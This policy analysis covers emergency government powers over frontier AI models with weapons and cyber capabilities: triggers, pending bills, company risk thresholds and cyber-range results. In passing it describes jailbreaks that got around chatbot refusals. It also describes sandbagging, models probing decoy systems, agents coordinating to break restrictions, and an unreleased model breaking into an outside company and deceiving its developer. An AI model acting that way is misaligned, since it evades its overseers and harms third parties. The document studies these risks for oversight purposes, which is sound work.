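# Emergency policy tools for frontier AI models with dangerous military or weapons-of-mass-destruction capabilities

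## Dangerous capabilities and the points where a government can act

An emergency power over AI is legal authority, prepared in advance, to restrict a specific model for a limited time. Officials may use it only after finding that a stated danger has appeared. This finding is called the trigger.

This section concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) added danger to the definition, so that a frontier model is one that *could* have capabilities that threaten public safety, whether or not anyone has found them yet. The paper uses "could" because dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and many of the precautions it proposes must be taken before anyone knows whether a model has them. A government faces the same difficulty,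 because it can stop nearly anything early in a model's life, when it has little evidence about the model, but can stop less by the time it has much more.

### From the training run to released weights

A developer first trains a model by running a very large body of text and code through a program that tries to predict each next fragment and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, as it goes. For practical purposes the weights are the model, so someone who copies the file that holds them can run the model on rented hardware and alter it without asking the developer. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, note that a thief may therefore be able to use a model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

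During training, a government can stop the run or set conditions on it. Nobody outside the company relies on the model yet, so a delay disrupts few people, but the government can only justify the order with a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Companies have paused or delayed training voluntarily. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened isolation and monitoring, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic postponed its next model's pre-training, usually the first stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution that no incident had prompted.

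Once there is a working model, the developer tests it and often lets outsiders test it too, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for the US government and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for the British government. A government now has test results to act on, and because the developer still controls every copy, delaying the release keeps the model from the public entirely. The government may have little time to act, however. UK AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. UK AISI published its results on 1 December.

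Companies also use models internally. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that, for 11 months, the filters that catch requests for help with biological weapons did not cover its contractors' exchanges with its models. A government power that takes effect only at public release would not have covered any of those exchanges. At this stage, a government can order the company to switch filters back on, limit which staff and contractors may use the model, or secure the model's weights.

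Most people use frontier models as an online service, through an app or by connecting their own software, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Safeguards between the user and the model (training, filters and access checks) are meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. For example, if someone asks Claude Fable 5.2 to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), a filter blocks the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

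A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, jailbroke four leading consumer chatbots from spring 2026 by rephrasing requests for attack plans. All four refused at first but then produced viable plans, each in under 12 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But if attempts were independent, fifty of them at 1.4% would give about an even chance of at least one success, so the provider also has to notice people who keep trying. Anthropic says it has caught people this way. In September 2026 it announced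 that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

A provider can adjust the safeguards of an online service at any time after release. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's filters to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had caught too much harmless work, but it kept virology and toxicology off limits (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A government can order a provider to tighten the safeguards, cut off some customers or withdraw the model. Because Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions, Fable 5.2 with strict safeguards for the public and Mythos 5.2 with looser ones mainly for vetted organisations, an order could remove one and leave the other. An order cannot take back the answers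 that users already have or undo distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's outputs.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, and no provider can then restrict its use. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer warned that people who hold the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Wasil and colleagues note that weights cannot be "unreleased". Once weights have been published or stolen, a government can at best slow the spread of copies.

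### Kinds of dangerous capability

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. Suppose that 5 in 100 untrained people can finish a difficult laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and that 20 in 100 can when they also have a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a similar ideal experiment for weapons, and explains that nobody can run it because the participants would have to make and release a weapon. Testers instead use harmless substitutes or easier tasks and infer uplift from the results.

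The fear with chemical and biological weapons is that a model could act as a constantly available expert adviser. Many people who might want such a weapon have nobody to tell them why a step failed, and a model good enough to do so would greatly increase the number who could succeed. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* against treating this as a single danger. Making a contagious virus, a nerve agent such as sarin or an improvised bomb involves different technical steps, so a test for one is a poor guide to the others. They criticize some companies for publishing results on pandemics but none on chemical or explosive attacks. Gray Swan now scores chemical and biological safeguards separately, which helps, but these scores do not measure what a model could do without the safeguards.

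Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment that few can obtain. Because these are scarce, help with evading export controls may matter more than advice on design. Hersman and Nelson list such help among the things AI can offer.

Some of the biological danger comes from specialised models rather than frontier models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised genome models to design 16 working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left such narrow models to other rules, so an emergency power that borrows their definition of frontier models will not cover these models.

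Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into computer systems by finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, and working through the network behind it. A model can carry out such an attack as well as advise on it. Other military uses, such as designing weapons, planning operations or controlling drones, get less attention in public tests, and for these uses the feared user is more often a rival state than a lone criminal. Wasil and colleagues imagine a foreign power that steals a model's weights and uses the model for both physical and cyber attacks.

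These last two groups are harder to govern than weapons recipes because many people have good reason to want them. Hardly anyone has a legitimate use for instructions for making sarin, but anyone who maintains software can use a model that finds flaws in it. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in the company's searches for vulnerabilities. The British government is also working on using frontier models to defend its networks, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by its technology department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Anderljung and colleagues thought that automated flaw-finding might eventually favour defenders over attackers, provided that defenders patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

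An order that switches off a strong cyber model also takes it away from the people using it to fix the systems it could be used to attack, and the government issuing the order may be using it too. A milder order also has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Biology safeguards cause the same problem to a lesser degree, as when Fable 5 refused harmless requests.

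### Where capabilities stood in December 2026

AI models' cyber capabilities rose steeply during 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks) that UK AISI built to resemble a small, weakly defended company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

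On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra would reach Critical, the top level of its own risk scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that, with suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. By 1 September the company had decided that Astra met this definition. Two days later it released Astra broadly with stronger protections and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI thus responded to the highest rating on its own scale by restricting the release rather than withholding the model.

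Outside testers were a little more reserved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attack on fully hardened targets. Then came Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest range. The institute spent five months building it with a security company, gave it the controls of a careful business and planted no way in. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, and UK AISI had expected no public model to get through in 2026. The results, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and in the coverage of it, were these:

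| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The test conditions favoured the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, one standard Windows protection was disabled, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal machines without first breaking in from outside. The router error makes the absolute result hard to interpret, but it does less to explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed in the same range. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned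 that the test does not prove AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation, though he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British ones unaided.

Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach this capability during 2027. Such forecasts are unreliable, but the trend supports his. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in cyber tests, and UK AISI has since found narrower gaps. If he is right, governments have at most about a year in which this capability is available only through services that providers can still change.

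Progress on chemical and biological weapons looks slower, though the evidence comes largely from the companies. Anthropic uses two capability levels, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because persistent weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. In November the company also concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's account of an exercise in which expert teams had 16 hours with the model. Of 16 participants in a bacteriophage task, 13 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report has so far scored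 above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model greatly speeds up reading and computation but is still poor at judging which ideas are new or would work. The blogger agreed with the company's conclusion but asked what higher number would have changed it, which is a fair complaint because the company both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has reached it.

### Where the idea of an emergency power came from

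The idea of specifying a danger and the response to it in advance comes from company safety policies. The Carnegie Endowment primer calls such promises if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. The primer's main example is a model that could guide a malicious amateur through producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer the model only where determined users would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree to this commitment. By mid-2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a policy of this kind. The policies were voluntary, though the primer noted that regulators could enforce similar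 rules.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies: a model that escapes its developer's control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and a publicly released model whose users bypass its safeguards to develop a biological weapon. If a model escaped, they proposed that within 48 hours the government should halt its further development, secure its weights and bring AI and national security experts together. They found no mention of AI in the National Preparedness Report, the federal survey of the country's readiness for disasters. Their recommendations included regular drills and written "triggers" that specify in advance when an emergency plan should start. Such a power was first used in practice in June 2026, with an order under existing law against Claude Fable 5.

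## How an emergency power differs from a ban on releasing models

Under any emergency power, a developer may offer a model until an official orders otherwise. In June 2026, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu of California, the US Commerce Department used export-control authority to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had already built both models, and they would have stayed as available as before if the department had done nothing.

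Pre-release approval and release bans start from the opposite position. Under pre-release approval, a developer may not release a model until an authority or a licensed evaluator has cleared it. A release ban forbids anyone to make a whole class of models available, and nobody has to find that any one of them is dangerous. The three instruments differ in these ways:

| | Emergency power | Pre-release approval | Release ban |
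|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | The government, that this model poses the stated danger | The developer, that this model meets the standard for release | The government, only that the model belongs to the banned class |
| When it applies | Once a danger appears, before or after release | Before release | From the day the law takes effect |
| Models affected | One or a few | Every model above a threshold | Every model in the class |
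| How long it lasts | Days or months, unless officials renew it | For each model, until the authority decides | Until lawmakers repeal it or a stated condition ends it |
| Cost if there is no danger | Preparation, such as testing and the means to shut a model down | Delay and testing for every model | The loss of every model in the class |
| If officials do nothing | The model stays available | The model stays off the market | The whole class stays off the market |

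The last row matters most, because officials will not always decide in time. Suppose ten new models are ready for release each year and one of them is dangerous. Officials decide in time on only six in ten, but their decisions are always right. Under an emergency power, no harmless model is held back, but the dangerous model is released in four years out of ten. Under an approval rule, the dangerous model is never released, but an average of 3.6 of the nine harmless models are delayed each year. Under a ban, none of the ten is released.

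With these invented numbers, approval is better than an emergency power if one dangerous release does more than nine times as much harm as holding back one harmless model. This threshold depends only on how rare dangerous models are. It stays the same however slow the officials are, because slowness raises both kinds of error equally. A ban looks worse than approval here because it also holds back the harmless models that officials would have cleared. It can be better than approval only if officials sometimes clear a dangerous model by mistake.

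### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced this bill as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard. It would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that either outperforms people in most domains or tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Three weeks earlier, a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had also covered systems that merely match people across "a broad range" of domains, a description that some would apply to models already on sale.

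The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which matters more for weapons. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says these include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds unauthorised cyberattacks and evading shutdown commands. Casar said the bill would immediately halt capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, so on a plain reading the ban could cover a model the company now sells. But someone would have to test each model for these characteristics, so a ban defined by capability needs much the same evidence as an emergency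 power.

The bill's pause on advanced AI would require far less evidence. It would apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and developers could not deploy any they had not yet released. Officials could enforce the pause by counting operations, but the count is a poor guide to danger because a small specialised model that designs viruses could fall below the threshold. Read literally, the ban on modifying systems could also stop a provider from retraining a released model to refuse dangerous requests more often, unless the law exempts safety fixes.

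The pause has no end date and would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. If Congress withheld the department's budget or the president left its posts empty, the pause would continue. Even an administration that dislikes AI regulation would therefore have a reason to staff the department quickly, but also to write weak rules.

After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before deploying it publicly. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill thus contains all three instruments: a permanent ban, an approval rule that follows a pause, and a power to act against individual systems.

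Company decision-makers and outsiders who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Employees without decision-making power would face a 10-year ban from the industry, and a company could lose its authorisation to operate, its assets and its legal existence. The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

When the bill was introduced, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gave it little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda from the first day. But the bill was still in committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January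 2027. President Trump, who can veto it, told the UN in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a bill with a similar aim in Britain.

### Prohibitions that leave the judgement to the developer

California's legislature passed a different kind of prohibition in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have barred a developer from releasing such a model, or using it internally for anything other than training, testing and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would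 cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the prohibition depended roughly on the model's uplift.

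Despite this apparent ban on release, a model would have gone on sale unless someone intervened. The developer itself decided whether the risk was unreasonable. It had to test the model and record the results first, but it could send the state its signed statement of compliance up to 30 days after release. If the attorney general disagreed, he had to sue and could ask the court for an injunction. He could seek a fine based on training costs only if a violation had caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, that fine could not exceed 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for a model that only just qualified.

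SB 1047 would still have made an emergency power easier to use. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so it would not have stopped others from running published weights.

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it along the lines of California's 2025 transparency law. That law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but does not forbid any release, so the RAISE prohibition probably did not survive. Anyone citing the act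 as a precedent should check the amended text first.

### Compulsory testing and powers to block

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Under their bill, the Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, using methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks it expects in the real world. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including training data and weights. A developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

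Under the bill, a developer that cooperates may release its model whatever the tests find. The department can only report the risks and recommend ways to contain them. If officials discovered that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, they would need another law to block its release.

The bill also leaves unclear what happens if the department does not set up the programme, though one more sentence would settle this. The department would have 90 days to set it up, but the rule against releasing a model without taking part has no delayed start date. A court might hold that nobody may release a large new model until the programme exists. It might equally hold that a developer complies as long as it has refused no request, in which case the department's inaction would not delay any release.

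Senate negotiators were working on a stronger power in September 2026. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to Reuters' reporting relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. By 14 September they had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

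A power to block lets a developer release a model unless the government objects, whereas pre-release approval requires the developer to get permission first. As with an emergency power, the government must justify stopping a release, and the release goes ahead if the government does nothing. However, the government can use a power to block without an emergency.

Dario Amodei's proposals of 30 November would apply earlier in a model's development. Common Dreams reports that he wants developers to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and to meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advance it further. Evaluators with nearly the same access as employees would work inside the companies. Independent testers would examine each model, and the government could block an unsafe one. This would work like an approval rule if developers had to wait for the test results,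 but it would be a power to block if they could release the model while testing continued. Amodei also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with many of these proposals but said that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one bill, an industry draft from October that took a very different approach. The draft would override some state AI laws and restrict the government's ability to block a model unless the model posed imminent catastrophic harm. An emergency power written this way limits the government's authority as well as granting it. The word "imminent" could make the power hard to use against biological weapons risks, because someone who gets dangerous help from a model may still need months of laboratory work, and a court could find the danger real but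 not imminent.

### Published weights and late discovery

Supporters of a ban argue that emergency orders come too late, and they are right about open-weight models. An order would have to come before the weights are published, when officials may have had little time to test the model. UK AISI, for example, published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra only after OpenAI had released the model. A government could still have restricted it in December only because OpenAI had kept the weights.

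This is a good reason to require approval before anyone publishes the weights of a highly capable model, but a weaker reason to keep such models from running as online services, since a provider can withdraw a service. A national ban also cannot stop a developer abroad from publishing weights. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act recognise this and want the United States to pursue international agreements and export controls.

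Their case rests on the companies' conduct as well as on weights. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. That was too harsh even at the time, because OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer. A stronger point in the release is that OpenAI, by the sponsors' account, took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had coordinated in July to break its restrictions. An emergency power depends on somebody noticing the danger, and OpenAI was the company best placed to notice this one.

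### Defenders, researchers and rivals

Opponents say bans take useful tools away from defenders and researchers. Casar replies that his bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. During the pause, people could apparently keep using advanced models already on the market, except any with the banned characteristics.

Defenders would miss the improvements in newer models, which can be as large as the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in UK AISI's hardest cyber range. A pause that began in August would have kept Astra from defenders and from attackers who rely on the same commercial services. For a few months the two effects might roughly cancel out. As the pause went on, open-weight models and foreign services would improve, and attackers could switch to them more freely than a bank or a hospital could. A pause therefore harms defenders more the longer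 it lasts, which makes the missing end date a bigger weakness than the pause itself.

The length of a pause also matters for international competition. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months rather than years in cyber tests. They are only a rough stand-in for foreign rivals, but if those rivals are about as close, a year-long pause could use up the American lead, while a six-week pause would not. An emergency order against a single model would weaken the American position less, although it would probably apply to one of the country's best models.

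Some groups that want tighter control of AI also prefer the narrower emergency power. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". It supports the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous (POLITICO, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

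### Acting on uncertain evidence

The main advantage of an emergency power is that a government can prepare it without knowing whether the danger will ever arise. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, takes this approach to AI systems that automate AI research. It recommends setting danger thresholds now, restricting the riskiest work only if a system crosses one, and choosing preparations with little downside if the danger never arises. The same reasoning applies to models with weapons capabilities, and companies already use it in the if-then commitments in their safety policies.

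To use an emergency power, officials must prove that a particular model is dangerous, and the evidence may be ambiguous. Mythos 5.2, for example, saved experts a great deal of time, but the plans they produced with it scored poorly for feasibility. The government would struggle to prove from these results that the model was dangerous, and Anthropic would struggle to prove it safe, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. An emergency power therefore makes it easy to prepare under uncertainty but hard to act, unless the law accepts weaker evidence for a short initial order.

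Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that judging models one by one must fail because nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers reliably. Companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They were criticising Amodei's proposals, but the objection applies equally to emergency powers. If officials cannot recognise a dangerous model, a ban can work better than an approval rule, because they will approve some dangerous models.

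The objection goes too far when applied to weapons capabilities. Tests have missed things, but they also showed a clear enough difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to justify treating the two differently. If tests were as poor as Westover and Sheffield believe, nobody could tell when it was safe to lift a ban. Their argument better supports the conclusion that a clean test result should never protect a model from later action.

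### Using the instruments together

A law can apply different rules to different steps. Requiring approval makes most sense for irreversible steps, especially publishing the weights of a model that may have dangerous capabilities. While officials decide, the developer can offer the model as an online service, where an emergency power is enough to deal with most dangers that appear. Bans suit capabilities that hardly anyone has a good reason to want. Forbidding the sale of a model specially trained to design nerve agents would do little harm to anyone, but a ban would not suit a model that finds software flaws, because many people have good reasons to use one.

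A fixed waiting period is a middle option between requiring approval for every release and relying on an emergency power. The developer notifies the government, hands over the model for testing and may release it after, say, 60 days unless officials object. American law already treats large mergers much like this. The companies give notice, usually wait 30 days, and may then complete the deal unless officials demand more information or go to court. If the government does nothing, a harmless model is delayed by 60 days rather than indefinitely, but a dangerous model can also be released if nobody reviews it in time. Because publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, developers should need explicit permission to do so, even after the waiting period ends.

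An approval rule also needs an emergency power. Testers can only examine a model with the tools available at the time, and after release somebody may find a new jailbreak or connect the model to better software. If the authority couldn't withdraw its approval quickly, it would have to stand by a decision it no longer thought was right.

Lawmakers who combine the instruments also have to decide which existing powers the new law replaces. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and the October industry draft would partly override them. If Congress enacted a narrow emergency power while removing state rules on ordinary risks, a model that was dangerous but did not yet pose an emergency could face fewer restrictions than before.

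## Deciding what sets off the power

A trigger must specify what officials have to find and how sure they have to be. If it is too loose, they can use the power against almost any frontier model, but if it is too strict, they may still be collecting proof when the developer publishes the weights. Lawmakers can base a trigger on a tested capability, a failure of safeguards, an incident or a forecast of imminent harm. Each misses something important, so a good law will probably use more than one.

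### Four possible triggers

A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended networks or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Officials can use it as soon as a working model exists, before anyone is harmed, and even if the company uses the model only internally. It also covers dangerous capabilities that safeguards block for ordinary users but that someone who stole the weights could still use.

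A trigger based on capability tests misses any ability the testers fail to draw out of the model. A model may improve once someone connects it to better tools, or it may sandbag, meaning it does worse in a safety test than in real use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for test methods that overcome sandbagging or for a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. Capability tests are also a poor guide to what a model does unasked. The National CIO Review reports that in OpenAI's tests without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into decoy systems 56% of the time, while the more capable Astra stayed within its task.

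A developer could game a capability trigger by testing half-heartedly, by testing an early version or, if it knows the test questions, by training the model to fail. An official could target a disfavoured company by choosing a test on which its model would set off the power, or by testing only that company's models. To prevent such favouritism, Anthropic (2026) sensibly proposes requiring the agency to hold all models of equal capability to the same standard.

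A safeguard trigger applies when a model's protections stop working, for instance because someone publishes a jailbreak or a company leaves its filters off, as Anthropic did for its contractors. It can detect changes after release, which a capability test from months earlier cannot. But it is useless against stolen weights, because a thief doesn't have to get past the provider's filters.

On its own, this trigger is also far too broad. Government investigators jailbroke all four of the chatbots they tested, so an official who wanted to act against a company could nearly always find a failure. The law should therefore count a failure only if the model has a dangerous capability and the jailbreak gives reliable access to it. A scale for grading jailbreaks, such as the one from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, could help lawmakers decide how serious a jailbreak must be to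 count. Developers might block only the exact wording that testers reported and call the problem fixed, so officials should retest with prompts the company has not seen.

An incident trigger requires something to have gone wrong outside a test. The evidence is harder to dispute and can expose dangers that nobody thought to test for, but it may arrive after people have died. How well the trigger works depends heavily on how an incident is defined. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, counts the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, and by then the weights could have been copied widely. Anthropic proposes a definition without that condition, which suits an emergency power much better.

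Incidents under SB 53 also include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unless the damage was enormous or somebody was hurt, this break-in would count as an incident only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. An emergency trigger should include near misses of this kind.

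Developers must report an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its models poorly has more time to report. Officials can also abuse a power triggered by an incident, by blaming a model for an attack that would have succeeded without it. The law should require evidence that the model contributed materially.

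A forecast trigger lets officials act because they expect serious harm soon. For example, intelligence agencies might learn that a terrorist group is using a particular model, or a developer might be about to publish a model's weights before anyone has finished testing it. This trigger can work before there is a test result or an incident. It is also the easiest to abuse, since nobody can disprove a forecast of an attack that the order supposedly prevented, and officials may keep their reasons secret. Developers can also skew forecasts by understating the risk, because they know most about their own models.

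Honest forecasts can also be wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% of novices with only the internet to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks, and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

The best main trigger is a dangerous capability combined with inadequate protection. An incident or near miss can serve as evidence of either. A forecast alone should justify at most a brief hold on an irreversible step, such as publishing weights.

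### Thresholds that companies and California use

Companies have already drafted much of the language that could define a trigger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared 12 company policies and found that nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's current definitions come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. The policy calls CB-1 "non-novel" and CB-2 "novel" weapons production. OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025.

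| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help with making or obtaining, and then using, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Developing and using a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more, without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need |
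| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help with creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical (biological and chemical) | An expert, or nobody if the model controls the equipment itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat |
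| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Anyone | Automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Someone who at most sets a broad goal | Working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Anyone, or the model acting alone | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |

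OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before the release of a model at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level. It has no such levels for nuclear weapons, which OpenAI treats as a research topic to handle in consultation with the US government, partly because the information is classified. A government that wants a model's nuclear weapons capabilities to set off its emergency power will therefore have to write its own threshold.

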